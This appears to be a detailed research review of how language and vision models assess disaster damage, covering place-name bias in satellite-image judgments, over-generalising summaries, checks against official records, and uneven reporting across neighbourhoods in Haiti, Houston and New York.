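Naming the place shown raised the false-alarm rate by 5.2 percentage points (uncertainty range 3.0 to 7.5), and the rate rose for 24 of the 27 models. The detection rate also rose, but the gap between the two rates barely changed, from 61.1 points without the name to 60.1 with it. The models answered "yes" more often when given the name, but they were no better at telling damaged areas from intact ones.

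The harm from including the name depends on how common damage is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images show damage. At the measured rates, a model would find about 34 of the 50 and raise about 70 false alarms without the name, compared with about 36 found and about 120 false alarms with it.

The results for the control places need more caution because the place names were false. A prompt might label a picture of Oklahoma as Marseille, for example. Some models may have detected the mismatch, which would explain why another disaster's name raised false alarms in the open-weight models (from 10.0% to 13.1%) but not in the proprietary ones (from 4.6% to 4.0%). Because the fivefold difference between 2.5% and 12.6% compares a false name with a true one, the 5.2-point difference is a better guide to what happens when a responder correctly says where an image comes from.

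The effect also varied widely around the average, from a fall of 2.9 points for one disaster to a rise of 28.6 points for the 2021 earthquake in southwestern Haiti. Among recent models, false alarms rose by 12.1 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and fell slightly for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Naming the place increased false alarms more when the models were also given a picture from before the disaster. On images of areas that a disaster had spared, the increase was 5.6 points with only the later picture and 16.9 points with both. This is surprising, since the model can use the earlier picture to check that nothing has changed. The study does not test why this happens, but a request to compare two dates may imply that something happened in between, and a famous place name may then suggest what it was.

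Chen and colleagues also asked the models for the percentage of buildings damaged, which is closer to the Houston task. For intact scenes, the place name raised estimates by 3.0 percentage points on average. Estimates rose for all 27 models, but the average increase was much smaller than the 46-point overestimate for ZIP code 77494.

### Where the models sent rescue teams

In a further test, the researchers had models choose a response to images taken after 21 disasters, which showed both intact and damaged sites. In the simpler task, a model saw one site and could recommend no action, monitoring, an inspection team or a search-and-rescue team. Models recommended one of the two teams for intact sites 7.8 percentage points more often when given the disaster's place name than when given a control name. Some of those choices may have been defensible, since inspecting an undamaged site near a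 disaster can be sensible.

The second task, which had a clearer right answer, gave the model one search-and-rescue team to send to either an intact site or a damaged one. One site carried the disaster's place name and the other a control name, and the researchers then swapped the names. Models sent the team to the intact site 10.6 points more often when that site had the disaster-linked name, and 26 of the 27 models showed the difference. This figure combines the effects of both names, because the damaged site had the control name whenever the intact site had the disaster-linked one.

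These were simulations without a human analyst, so they measure what models recommend and not where teams would go.

### What the models had learned about past disasters

The effect could come from a general association between some regions and danger, so the researchers tested different details of the place and date. The country, the coordinates or the date alone each raised false alarms by less than 2 points. The place name and the month of the disaster together raised them by 14.2 points, although the request did not mention a disaster.

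When asked without a picture whether a new image of the place in that month would show damage, the models answered "yes" 80.3% of the time. An analyst with a blurred photograph of Beirut's port from August 2020 could reasonably start from the same assumption. But when the researchers replaced the picture with a plain grey image, the models still wrongly reported damaged buildings in 9.2% of answers with the place and date, compared with 0.8% without them.

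The date was misleading for pictures taken before the disaster, but the effect also appeared when the date was right. In nine open-weight models, selected because the place and date raised their false alarms, the false-alarm rate on post-disaster pictures of spared areas rose from 13.6% to 32.8%.

Chen and colleagues tested whether knowledge of the disasters was responsible by measuring that knowledge in ten open-weight models, using text alone. They checked whether each model linked a description of each disaster to the right place, preferred a true account to an altered one, and answered factual questions correctly. Disasters on which the models scored higher tended to have larger effects, with a rank correlation of 0.55 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). The death toll was more weakly correlated with the size of the effect, at 0.26.

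More direct evidence came from pictures of disasters in 2025 and 2026 that the models did not recognise. Naming the actual places and dates did not raise the false-alarm rate in open-weight models (5.9% without, 3.6% with), but substituting those of famous disasters raised it to 23.7%. In proprietary models, even the actual places and dates raised the rate, from 1.4% to 3.5%, and those of famous disasters raised it to 7.3%.

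The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of the ten open-weight models, and these separated damaged from intact scenes equally well whether or not the request named the place. When the researchers blocked the later parts of the request from drawing on the place and date, false alarms in the nine affected models fell from 32.8% to 11.3%. The models still had the visual evidence when the place was named, but they gave too much weight to what they had learned about the place.

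Better models may not remove the effect of a place's reputation on damage estimates. Within three model families, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an effect about 11 points larger, probably because larger models retain more about past disasters.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The researchers tried common safeguards against the stronger version of the effect, in which the request includes both the place and the date. Without a safeguard, the effect was 14.5 points.

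| Safeguard | Effect remaining (points) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to use only the image | 3.3 | Detection 21.3 points lower |
| Withhold damage reports with a stated confidence below 95 out of 100 | 4.0 | Detection 20.8 points lower, 26.2% of cases unanswered |
| Answer only if five attempts agree | 13.0 | 17.3% of cases unanswered |
| Answer only if the reply is the same with and without the place and date | 0, by design | 16.5% of cases unanswered |

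The first remedy is the easiest to use, but a rescue service would rarely accept so many missed sites. The wording may have caused some of the misses, because it told the model to answer "no" if the image showed no damaged buildings but didn't also remind it to answer "yes" if there were any. A more balanced instruction might lead to fewer misses, though the study did not test one.

Asking five times barely helped because the models repeated the same mistake. The researchers could run this test on only 19 models, for which the effect was 13.1 points before the remedy. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in text. They had models answer each question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning. On synthetic financial texts, all ten answers fell into one group for 99% of the questions that the model got wrong. An automated check based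 on this grouping would have missed nearly all of those errors, though the grouping may have been too coarse to separate summaries that differ in one detail.

Comparing a model's replies with and without the place and date looks more promising, if people can review the 16.5% of cases where they differ. This check would still miss false alarms that occur even when no place is named. Leaving the name out doesn't fully solve the problem either, because models can guess the location from the image. In a separate test on undamaged residential areas, open-weight models were shown images from countries without recent major conflict. They reported damage in 19.3% of the images they placed in a conflict-affected country and in 6.9% of the others.

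Adding outside measurements to the prompt only partly reduced the effect. An automated damage detector's estimate cut it to 8.2 points, and even the true share of damaged buildings cut it only to 6.6 points. This supports the approach of Franchi and colleagues in New York, where a statistical model made the final estimate and the vision model only labelled images.

### Remembered disasters and retrieved reports

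The Houston overestimate apparently arose because the system applied regional reports to one ZIP code. In the satellite tests, no report in the prompt mentioned a disaster, and the models overestimated damage because of what they had learned in training. The two problems need different remedies. Labelling each tweet with the place it describes would not remove the model's knowledge of Harvey, and hiding a ZIP code's name would not help if the prompt were full of regional news.

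The Houston models may have learned about Harvey in training, so the 75% estimate for 77494 may reflect that knowledge as well as the tweets. However, the estimate for 77061 was 0.5% despite the storm's fame, which suggests that a specific report can override such knowledge. Researchers could test whether prior knowledge affects the estimates by replacing the city, storm and ZIP codes with invented ones and leaving the reports otherwise unchanged. If the estimate for 77494 stayed near 75%, the tweets alone would be enough to explain it.

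The image tests show that a place name can change a damage estimate when the evidence stays the same, but not how large the effect would be for posts and calls. A clear photograph shows the whole area being assessed, whereas a few posts leave most of a district undescribed, so a model may rely more on what it learned about the place in training. Chen and colleagues say that they did not test systems that retrieve reports about new disasters.

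Text experiments give mixed evidence. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested what happens when a supplied text contradicts a model's trained knowledge. Four of five models followed the text in about 94 to 100% of cases. That would limit the influence of a place's reputation when a local report is available. But the prompts did not explicitly call up the competing knowledge, as a famous place name may.

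A place's reputation could affect damage estimates more when the reports are vague. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, gave 11 models simulated emergency calls that differed only in a detail such as a person's religious dress, gender or race. These details changed the priority the models assigned when it was unclear how serious the incident was, but had little effect when it was clear. The researchers kept the caller's location constant, so the result is only an analogy for place reputation. It suggests testing place names first on districts like 77494, where the printed tweets included no local report.

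### Over-generalisation in written summaries

A model can also broaden a report's claims while summarising it, without adding anything about the place. The largest direct measurement of this, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. It checked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping the limits on whom it covers, moving a past result into the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation. In one case, the original text reported that a drug improved blood sugar over 26 weeks at two stated doses in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for that group.

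Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion of this kind. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3 70B. They also compared three models with experts who had summarised the same 100 full articles for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

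Some of these changes have close parallels in crisis summaries, where "Water covered the road at 7 a.m." can become "the road is flooded", and "residents of two streets" can become "residents". But Peters and Chin-Yee did not measure whether models move a finding from one place to another, or whether the broader statements were false. The study's rates also may not apply directly to crisis summaries. Llama 3.3 70B broadened the most conclusions in the study but had the lowest flood-extent error in the first Houston experiment.

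Newer systems still overstate their sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined long reports that seven systems wrote from many documents. For each main conclusion, the method gathered supporting and limiting evidence from the cited sources, and a judge model rated the overstatement from 1 to 5. Conclusions rated 3 or higher counted as materially overstated. Across four sets of research questions, their share was 23 to 32% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 45 to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

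Those shares may be too high, because a person who rated a sample agreed with only 62% of the judge's ratings of 3 or more. The researchers also describe "scope expansion", a recurring pattern in which a result from one setting becomes a general rule. This is the closest match to regional over-generalisation, but they do not count it separately.

General instructions to be accurate did not help in either study that tested them. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, and asking for a careful answer slightly increased the place-name effect in the satellite tests. Singha Roy and colleagues had more success when they gave models the full documents and specific instructions to match each claim to its evidence. The two changes together cut the share of materially overstated conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and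 from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5, while either change alone had a much smaller effect.

A crisis system would probably need to give the model the area each report describes, as well as the report's full text. The Houston model had the full text of each tweet, but many tweets did not name the place they described. An instruction to limit a claim to its proper area can work only if the model has that information.

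## Comparisons of model-written assessments with official records

Researchers have also checked complete model-written reports and estimates from real disasters against official records. These comparisons show how far the outputs differ from the records, but little about why. A wrong number can come from the model giving one report too much weight, from posts that never contained the right number, or from a mistake in the record.

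### Reports that cover the topics but lack the figures

*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* compares 261 model-written situation reports with 121 professional ones from five disasters: Cyclone Idai, Hurricanes Irma and Maria, an earthquake in Puebla, Mexico, and floods in Kerala, India. Two DeepSeek models wrote the 261 reports from up to 400 English-language tweets for each day.

To measure completeness, the researcher used a language model to list the kinds of information in 56 professional reports on Idai, and reduced the list to 15 topics, such as casualties, displacement and funding. A judge model then gave each report one point for each topic it covered, half a point for each it partly covered and nothing for each it left out, and the average was the report's score.

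On Idai, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, the best model reports averaged 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the other three judges all scored the professional reports higher. The best model also had the advantage of receiving the 15 topics as headings. The judges read only the first 20,000 characters of each report, which further disadvantaged the professional reports because more than half of those on Idai were longer. When Gemini judged 12 long reports in full, their scores rose by an average of 0.056, about nine times the 0.006 difference between the model and professional reports.

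A report can cover a topic without weighing the evidence on it. A report that says 70% of Hillside is under water, when the true figure is 10%, still covers physical damage and earns the point. A report that says 2% of Millbrook is under water because of a single denial also earns it.

For Idai, Irma and Maria, a stricter test used a program to extract the numbers from the model reports and from official reports of the same day and check for exact matches. The model reports reproduced 11.0%, 5.4% and 8.9% of the official figures respectively. They did better on deaths, injuries and missing people, with 33.0%, 52.1% and 12.5%.

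Most of the official figures were not in the tweets. The program found only 14.3 to 19.6% of them anywhere in the day's tweets. The researcher checked a sample of these results by hand and found that 45 of the 50 figures marked as absent were in fact absent, but only four of the 25 marked as present were real matches. The other 21 were coincidences, as when an official count of 12 damaged clinics matches a tweet about 12 volunteers.

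Correcting for both kinds of mistake gives a rough estimate of how many official figures the tweets contained:

0.143 × 4/25 + 0.857 × 5/50 ≈ 0.11

Starting from 19.6% instead of 14.3% gives almost the same answer, so perhaps one official figure in nine was available to the models. Because the samples are so small, the true share could be anywhere from a few per cent to nearly a quarter.

Exact matching can also miss genuine matches because it does not allow for rounding, so "about 1,000" does not match 1,007. The hand check did not cover matches between model reports and official reports, so the range of 5.4 to 11.0% could be too high or too low.

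The models rarely invented numbers. Between 85.4 and 90.1% of the figures in their reports matched the day's tweets, and 24 of the 25 matches that the researcher checked were genuine. But this test can't detect the contrary-report error or regional over-generalisation, because it only checks whether a number appears in the tweets. If ten tweets report 30 deaths and one reports three, either number counts as a match. A death toll for a whole province also counts as a match if the model assigns it to one town.

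Better source material would solve part of the problem. In *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting*, Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri (2025) gave their system 1,117 documents about 13 crises, many from the United Nations information service ReliefWeb, and had it cite its sources. They rated 86.3% of its answers as relevant. Its citations scored above 76% for both precision and recall, two measures of how well citations support the text.

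A model can cite evidence accurately and still weigh it badly. In ZIP code 77061, the Houston model quoted the resident's denial word for word and gave the tweet's ID number. The answer would have passed a citation check, even though its estimate was 57 points too low.

### News assigned to the wrong county

In *Assessing On-the-Ground Disaster Impact Using Online Data Sources*, Vishnubhatla, Jeong and colleagues (2025) measured part of a separate problem, locating reports correctly. They gathered news articles and Reddit posts about US disasters in 2017. Models summarised the material for each county and estimated whether property damage was low, medium or high, and whether anyone had died. The researchers compared these estimates with SHELDUS, a database of recorded losses by county.

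The articles came from searches that paired the type of disaster with a county's name, such as "flood Merced", and a language model removed irrelevant results. A hand check of 12 articles per disaster showed how often this method matched articles to the wrong county. For Hurricane Harvey, all 12 articles were relevant to the disaster, but only three were about the right county. Eleven were about the right county for flooding in California, and none were for a storm system that crossed Colorado, Oklahoma, Texas, New Mexico and Missouri.

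Articles assigned to the wrong place can cause regional over-generalisation even if the model reads them accurately, because they are labelled as local evidence. Vishnubhatla and colleagues say that wrong locations sometimes misled the models, but they don't count the cases.

Their scores don't reveal these cases either, because a system can over-generalise and still score well when a disaster is widespread. The scores are macro-F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses, weights each damage level equally, and reaches 1 for perfect answers. With news articles, GPT-4o scored 0.543 on property damage for Harvey but only 0.306 for the California flooding, although the California articles were much better located. This may be because many counties near Harvey's path had heavy losses, so an article about a neighbouring county often led to the right answer.

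GPT-4o did better at judging whether anyone had died, scoring between 0.625 and 0.692 across the five disasters in this test. This question requires little weighing of one report against another, because a single reliable report of a death is enough to answer yes, whereas estimating property damage requires some idea of how many buildings were undamaged.

Some of the disagreement came from the official record. News articles and Reddit posts described deaths and injuries in Orange County, Florida, during Irma, but SHELDUS recorded none. The database counts direct losses, whereas online reports may include deaths only loosely connected to the storm. A model that summarised the news correctly could therefore be marked wrong when checked against SHELDUS.

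The researchers also had people judge property damage, injuries and deaths in 12 counties, making 36 judgments in all. Agreement with SHELDUS was moderate for both people and models, with a Cohen's kappa of around 0.5. Kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If chance would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.5 means the two sides agreed 75% of the time. Property damage caused the most disagreement because the medium level was hard to recognise from news reports. A model's failure to recover the official category from the news is weak evidence of bad reasoning if people can't reliably recover it either.

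Global records have similar gaps. *The Course of News Events* (2026) describes EM-DAT, a database of more than 27,000 disasters that researchers often treat as ground truth. EM-DAT excludes events that don't meet its criteria and lacks information about some that do.

### Earthquake estimates and where they were weakest

Earthquakes allow a finer comparison, because residents near and far from the epicentre report how strongly they felt the shaking. *A Multimodal, Multilingual, and Multidimensional Pipeline for Fine-grained Crowdsourcing Earthquake Damage Evaluation* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) used about 91,000 tweets, some with pictures, about the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquake in California and the 2021 Fukushima earthquake in Japan. Three models inferred where each tweet came from and rated the local effects from 1 (not felt) to 10 (extreme). The researchers compared the average rating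 for each city with answers to "Did You Feel It?", a public questionnaire run by the US Geological Survey.

Agreement with the questionnaire varied greatly. For Ridgecrest, Qwen had the highest correlation, 0.78. For Fukushima, Qwen and LLaVA both had a correlation of 0.47, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had a correlation of only 0.04, so its city averages were almost unrelated to what residents reported.

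All three models were less reliable at high levels of damage and performed better in densely populated areas, so a badly damaged small town is likely to be among the hardest places to assess. The ratings generally fell with distance from the epicentre, as shaking does, though less clearly for Fukushima. For Ridgecrest, many of Gemini's high ratings were within 200 kilometres of the epicentre, especially in populous places such as Los Angeles. Ma and colleagues interpret this as an ability to focus on high-risk cities, but it could also reflect the number of posts, since a large city produces more exaggerated reports as well as more accurate ones.

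Correlation is a poor test for regional over-generalisation. If three cities have true levels of 3, 4 and 5 and a model rates them 6, 7 and 8, the correlation is 1 even though every rating is three levels too high. Alarming national news could raise all the ratings equally without affecting the correlation, which would fall only if the news also distorted the differences between cities.

The correlation also ignores cities for which the model found no posts. Qwen had the best result for Ridgecrest but located fewer posts there, over a smaller area, than the other models.

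The contrary-report error is less likely in this design because the models rated each tweet separately and the researchers averaged the ratings. One contradicting tweet has a fiftieth of the weight in a city with 50 tweets, but it determines the result if it is the city's only tweet.

The wording of the instructions also affected the ratings. In a test on a small sample of tweets, Gemini's average rating for Fukushima ranged from 1.2 to 4.6 across seven versions of the same request. The tweets did not change, so a system can give an area the wrong rating even when it has suitable evidence.

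The questionnaire also relies on voluntary reports, so it may share some of Twitter's gaps and exaggerations. *Gemini & Physical World* (2024) used it to check an earlier model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose estimates generally fell within the middle half of residents' answers. Because there were so few posts, the researchers limited this comparison to the city that supplied most of them.

### Matching the record without using the posts

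A model can also match an official record from memory. In *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media*, Jeong, Vishnubhatla and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify causes and effects in about 20,000 tweets about Hurricanes Irma and Harvey. The models chose factors from a fixed list and linked them in pairs, for example from heavy rain to flooding. The researchers compared these links with those explicitly supported by reports from NOAA, the US weather agency.

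Between 62 and 66% of the links from GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 matched NOAA's official reports, and the models found 37 to 57% of the links in those reports. Random guesses matched 5 or 6% of the time. An unmatched link may still be true, because the reports do not describe every effect of a storm.

The researchers then gave the models only tweets that contained no useful information about the disaster. All the links GPT-5.5 produced for Irma still matched the official reports, though they covered only 28% of the links in those reports. For Harvey, 47% of its links matched. Grok 4.3 declined to answer for Harvey, but 80% of its links for Irma were correct. These answers probably came from the models' training, since the tweets could not have supplied them. Agreement with an official report is therefore weak evidence that a model has read the posts well, particularly for a famous storm.

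The study can't detect the contrary-report error because its method ignores how many tweets support a link. The models read tweets in batches of 20, and the researchers merged duplicate links from different batches. A link found in one batch therefore counted as much as a link found in several hundred. The study can't detect regional over-generalisation either, because the links apply to the whole storm rather than to particular places.

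### What an average can hide

Even with perfect records and no help from memory, a dangerous system can look as good as a safer one, because an average hides rare large misses. Suppose two systems estimate flood extent in 200 districts. The first is off by 10 percentage points everywhere. The second is off by 7 points in 190 districts and by 67 points in the other ten. Its mean absolute error is the same:

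(190 × 7 + 10 × 67)/200 = 10 percentage points

Squaring the errors, averaging them and taking the square root gives large misses more weight. On that measure, the first system still scores 10 points and the second scores about 16.5. Responders would find it simpler if researchers stated how many estimates missed by more than, say, 30 points, and in which direction. In Houston, one model had an average error of about 13 points but missed by 37 on one estimate.

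Combining different kinds of messages in one score causes a similar problem. In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs*, Imran, Chen and colleagues (2024) had six models sort tweets from 19 disasters by type. GPT-4o scored above 0.80 on messages of sympathy and on reports of deaths and injuries, but all three GPT models scored below 0.60 on urgent requests. GPT-4o labelled 24% of those requests as rescue, volunteering or donation efforts. Newer models may do better, but only separate scores for each type would show whether they have improved on urgent requests.

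### How to test for the two errors directly

A direct test needs accurate local truth and control over the reports that the model receives. Researchers could use a detailed flood survey or simulation to establish which buildings and streets were under water, and then write reports from residents at known locations. Invented place names would stop the model from drawing on memories of a real disaster. The researchers could then change one part of the evidence at a time:

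| Starting evidence | Change | Sign of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Eight independent reports of water in a badly flooded district | Add one resident's "no flooding here" | The estimate collapses instead of falling slightly |
| Eight copies of one false flood report about a dry district | Add one resident's correct "no flooding here" | The estimate hardly changes |
| Ten reports from random places in a mostly dry district | Make the regional news more alarming | The estimate rises almost as much as the regional news suggests |
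| Many reports from a badly flooded district | Remove them, as a power cut might | The estimate falls towards zero instead of becoming less certain |

A partial-pooling calculation could give the expected size of each change. The test has to include correct contrary reports, because otherwise a system could pass by ignoring everyone who disagrees with the majority. The test could also show whether attaching plausibility labels to posts, as Douglas and colleagues propose, helps a system weigh them better.

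The last row of the table is based on a fault that Xiao and colleagues list in their revised error analysis. Some ZIP codes that had flooded but had no local tweets or 311 calls received estimates near zero. They don't say how many ZIP codes this affected.

Measuring how often rare errors occur takes many trials. If a system makes no large errors in 300 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. The 207 Houston ZIP codes are not independent trials, because they share one storm and much of the same news coverage.

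When nobody yet knows the truth about a real disaster, Xiao and colleagues suggest rerunning the system on random selections of the retrieved documents and measuring how much the estimates vary. With 20 tweets, each rerun could draw 20 at random, with repeats allowed. Any given tweet would then be missing from (19/20)^20, or about 36%, of the reruns. If the denial in ZIP code 77061 caused the low estimate, many of the reruns without it should give higher estimates, and an analyst could see that the result depended on one tweet.

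This check would be much less useful for ZIP code 77494. If all the retrieved tweets describe other places, every selection contains the same kind of regional news, so the estimates could agree closely and still all be far too high.

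## Observational studies of who reports and from where

To find out how often damage goes unreported, researchers compare where messages come from with independent records of the damage. They need these records because resampling the retrieved tweets can't recover reports that nobody sent.

### Text messages and destroyed buildings in Haiti

After the earthquake of 12 January 2010, people in Haiti could text their location and needs to a free number. Volunteers translated the messages and put them on an online map run on Ushahidi, a platform for collecting reports from the public. That October, iRevolutions' *How Crowdsourced Data Can Predict Crisis Impact* (2010) announced that the reports could help predict where buildings were structurally damaged. The reports appeared on the map almost immediately, while about 600 experts took two months to assess the damage from aerial images.

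Corbane, Lemoine and Kauffmann (2012), in *Relationship between the spatial distribution of SMS messages reporting needs*, compared the locations of 1,645 reports with those of 161,281 buildings, 33,796 of them beyond repair, in an area of Port-au-Prince about nine kilometres across. They counted the ruined buildings within a given distance of each report and compared the average with the number expected if the locations of reports and ruined buildings were independent. At distances between about 1 and 3.5 kilometres, there were more ruined buildings than expected. Below 1 kilometre the difference was not significant, so the reports could indicate which part of the city was damaged but not which street.

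Corbane and colleagues suggest that people may have moved to safer places before texting. Vague addresses also made the pattern less clear, and the map had 17 different messages at one location, Delmas 73.

The same test found that reports also clustered around undamaged buildings, though less strongly. That fits an objection from Benetech, which does statistical work on human rights abuses. In *Crowdsourced data is not a substitute for real statistics*, Ball, Klingner and Lum (2011) argue that the messages mainly showed where there were buildings. Lum rebuilt the dataset as closely as the published details allowed, with 1,651 messages and 33,153 damaged buildings. Once she controlled for the presence of buildings, the messages added little or nothing to a prediction of the damage, and even had a weak negative correlation with it. Most of the messages asked for food, water or medical help,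 and the badly damaged neighbourhood of Saint Antoine sent very few.

Three invented districts show how a positive correlation can turn negative:

| District | Buildings | Destroyed | Texts | Share destroyed | Texts per 100 buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 20% | 5 |
| Market | 500 | 125 | 20 | 25% | 4 |
| Outskirts | 100 | 40 | 2 | 40% | 2 |

Districts with more texts have more destroyed buildings, but only because they have more buildings of every kind. Relative to its size, the worst-hit district sends the fewest texts. The number of buildings is a confounding factor. In *Issues with Crowdsourced Data Part 2* (2011), Ball and colleagues compare it to age, which makes children's shoe sizes correlate with reading ability.

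Patrick Meier of Ushahidi disputed the reanalysis in iRevolutions' *An Open Letter to the Good People at Benetech* (2011). He wrote that a more elaborate model, a Tobit analysis, gave a positive correlation. Lum replied that Tobit models suit continuous data, not counts of messages. Meier's practical objection is stronger. Detailed building maps are often unavailable after a disaster, and making one for Haiti was slow and expensive. Without a map, even a rough guide to where buildings stood would have been of some use.

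The two sides were partly answering different questions. A rescue service looking for the largest number of collapsed buildings could use either a map or the messages. A system that estimates flood extent or damage severity needs the proportion affected, which is hard to infer from the number of messages without data on how many people could have sent one.

Corbane and colleagues then built a model that mapped damage from the reports, and its map looked much like the map of actual damage. But they fitted the model to 1,000 of the ruined buildings in the same city, so the resemblance doesn't show that it could have predicted the damage beforehand. A formal check also found variation that the model didn't capture.

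The choice of source also affects which subjects come up. In *Variation in Situational Awareness Information due to Selection of Data Source*, Sarol, Dinh and Diesner sorted 26,849 tweets, 7,512 news articles and 14,424 blog posts about the Haiti earthquake by main topic. Relief efforts, including search and rescue, were the main topic of 10.8% of the news articles but only 0.3% of the tweets, partly because tweets are short and most had no clear main topic. Donations were the main topic of 1.8% of the articles and 5.9% of the tweets. A system that read only tweets would still have found many appeals for money and few accounts of rescue work.

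### Tweets during Hurricanes Sandy and Harvey

The best-known evidence that tweets can indicate damage comes from Hurricane Sandy, which struck the eastern United States in 2012. *Rapid assessment of disaster damage using social media activity* examined 50 metropolitan areas and found that tweets per person correlated strongly with economic damage per person. Dividing by population avoids the simplest form of the problem in Haiti, where larger places had both more reports and more damage. The researchers also checked the result against other disasters.

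In *Social and geographical disparities in Twitter use during Hurricane Harvey*, Zou, Lam and colleagues used a 1% random sample of all Twitter posts to calculate what share of local tweets concerned the storm in each of 76 counties in Texas and Louisiana. They then looked for county characteristics that predicted this share, and found that rain explained only part of the difference between counties.

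Over the whole period, household income predicted a county's share of storm tweets almost as strongly as rainfall did (standardised coefficients of 0.364 and 0.374). Counties with more residents aged 17 to 29 also had a higher share. In the nine days from landfall, rainfall had the largest coefficient (0.587), but counties with more mobile homes (−0.357), more households headed by women (−0.232) and more homes without a telephone (−0.180) had a lower share of storm tweets than counties with similar rainfall. The mobile-home coefficient means that a county one standard deviation above average in mobile homes had a share about 0.36 standard deviations lower, with the other variables in the model held constant.

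These are county averages, so they don't show that poorer residents posted less than their richer neighbours. The researchers chose the predictors by a stepwise search through 17 candidates, which can pick different ones when the data change slightly. They also left out counties with fewer than 50 tweets in their comparison sample. This was sensible, because percentages based on a few tweets are unreliable, but it removed the counties that tweeted least from a study of who posts little. In their earlier work on Sandy, the same threshold excluded 65 of 191 counties.

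Requests for rescue show a different pattern. *Social Media for Emergency Rescue* (2021) mapped pleas for help posted on Twitter during Harvey and found more of them in neighbourhoods that were poorer and harder hit. This need not contradict Zou and colleagues. People ask for rescue only when they need it, but a count of all storm tweets also includes those from people with dry houses and good connections, who can discuss the hurricane all day. Developers would therefore do better to count requests for rescue separately.

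The size of the areas also affects the result. *Examining Data Imbalance in Crowdsourced Reports for Improving Flash Flood Situational Awareness* (2022) describes work by Samuels and colleagues, who divided Harris County into hexagons of different sizes, compared tweets with Harvey damage in each, and got better results with larger hexagons.

A strong correlation across large areas can hide the opposite pattern within them. Suppose a city has two equally populous districts. One has 20% damage and sends 8 posts per 1,000 people, and the other has 40% damage and sends 4. In a second city, also split into two equally populous districts, one has no damage and sends 3 posts per 1,000 people, and the other has 10% damage and sends 1. The first city averages 30% damage and 6 posts, and the second averages 5% damage and 2 posts. So the worse-hit city posts more, even though the worse-hit district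 in each city posts less. The result for 50 metropolitan areas is therefore good evidence about which city needs help, but much weaker evidence about which ZIP code does.

### Neighbourhoods that rarely call

With 311 calls, the basic difficulty is that one number has two possible causes. Leaving false reports aside:

chance of a report = chance of flooding × chance that someone reports a flood

The same call records could come from a street that floods in half of storms and whose residents report one flood in five, or from a street that floods in one storm in five and whose residents report half of the floods. In both cases, the street has a 10% chance of producing a report in a storm.

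Qin, Jia and Farzan (2026), in *A Latent Model of Street-Level Urban Flood Prediction Using Open Data*, tried to separate the chance that a street floods from the chance that someone reports it. They used 12,604 floods on individual stretches of street in New York City between October 2020 and December 2024. Their model predicts flooding from rain, tides, terrain and the street network, and predicts reporting from the population and social make-up of each census tract. They trained it on the first 24 months of each 30-month period and tested it on the remaining six.

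Modelling reporting as a separate step improved predictions. When trained only on residents' reports, the model scored 0.852 at predicting floods that sensors had detected, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An ordinary model with the same inputs but without that step scored 0.608. An ordinary model trained only on sensor data scored 0.931 at predicting sensor readings but 0.489, no better than chance, at predicting reports. Neither source is a neutral record, since the sensor network was set up mainly to watch for coastal floods, while residents also report water from heavy rain.

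The method works only if it correctly separates the factors that cause flooding from those that affect reporting. If older drains make floods more common in districts with many tenants, for example, and the model has no data on drains, it may attribute the extra reports to tenants being more likely to report a flood. Adding sensor data to the training also made the predictions worse, which is odd for a model meant to estimate true flooding. Qin and colleagues suggest that late reports or differences in flood depth may be responsible.

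Studies do not yet agree on which neighbourhoods under-report. Qin and colleagues found more reporting in tracts with larger and younger populations, as earlier studies had. Unlike earlier studies, they found less reporting where more residents were white and where more residents rented. Income had no clear effect. Their text contradicts their published coefficient on whether tracts with a larger area report more or less. Correcting a city's flood map for under-reporting could improve it or make it worse, depending on which study the developer used.

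Other methods avoid relying on demographics alone. Qin and colleagues cite a Bayesian spatial model from 2024 and a 2026 system that combines residents' reports with government ratings. Spatial models such as BayFlood draw on reports from neighbouring tracts. Government ratings help if inspectors visit places whether or not anyone complains. Analysts can also use duplicate reports. Once one resident has reported a flooded junction, analysts know about the flooding, and the time until the next call suggests how readily people there use the line.

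### When emergency lines fill up

Emergency calls are usually more precise than posts because an operator can ask questions. In Liguria, Italy, operators record the caller's identity, the location and the type of emergency before passing the call on. Lelow and Marincioni's *The European emergency number 112* compared calls with Twitter and Facebook posts during the storm that hit the region in October 2018. It found that the calls gave more accurate information, while the posts needed more processing and were not always reliable.

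The Ligurian centre handled 9,897 calls on 29 October and 6,628 the next day, its highest volume since it opened in 2017. Like Houston's 911 count, these figures leave out callers who never got through. If a centre can answer 1,000 calls an hour, its log will show 1,000 whether 1,000 or 4,000 people are trying, so the count stops rising even as the emergency gets worse.

Some requests for help that are missing from call records appear as posts instead, as Hooey's did in Houston. *How do people describe locations during a natural disaster* (2020) cites a survey of 195 Twitter users in and around Houston, about 76% of whom considered Twitter very or extremely useful for seeking help. The survey excludes people without an account by design, and it can't show how many residents reached nobody.

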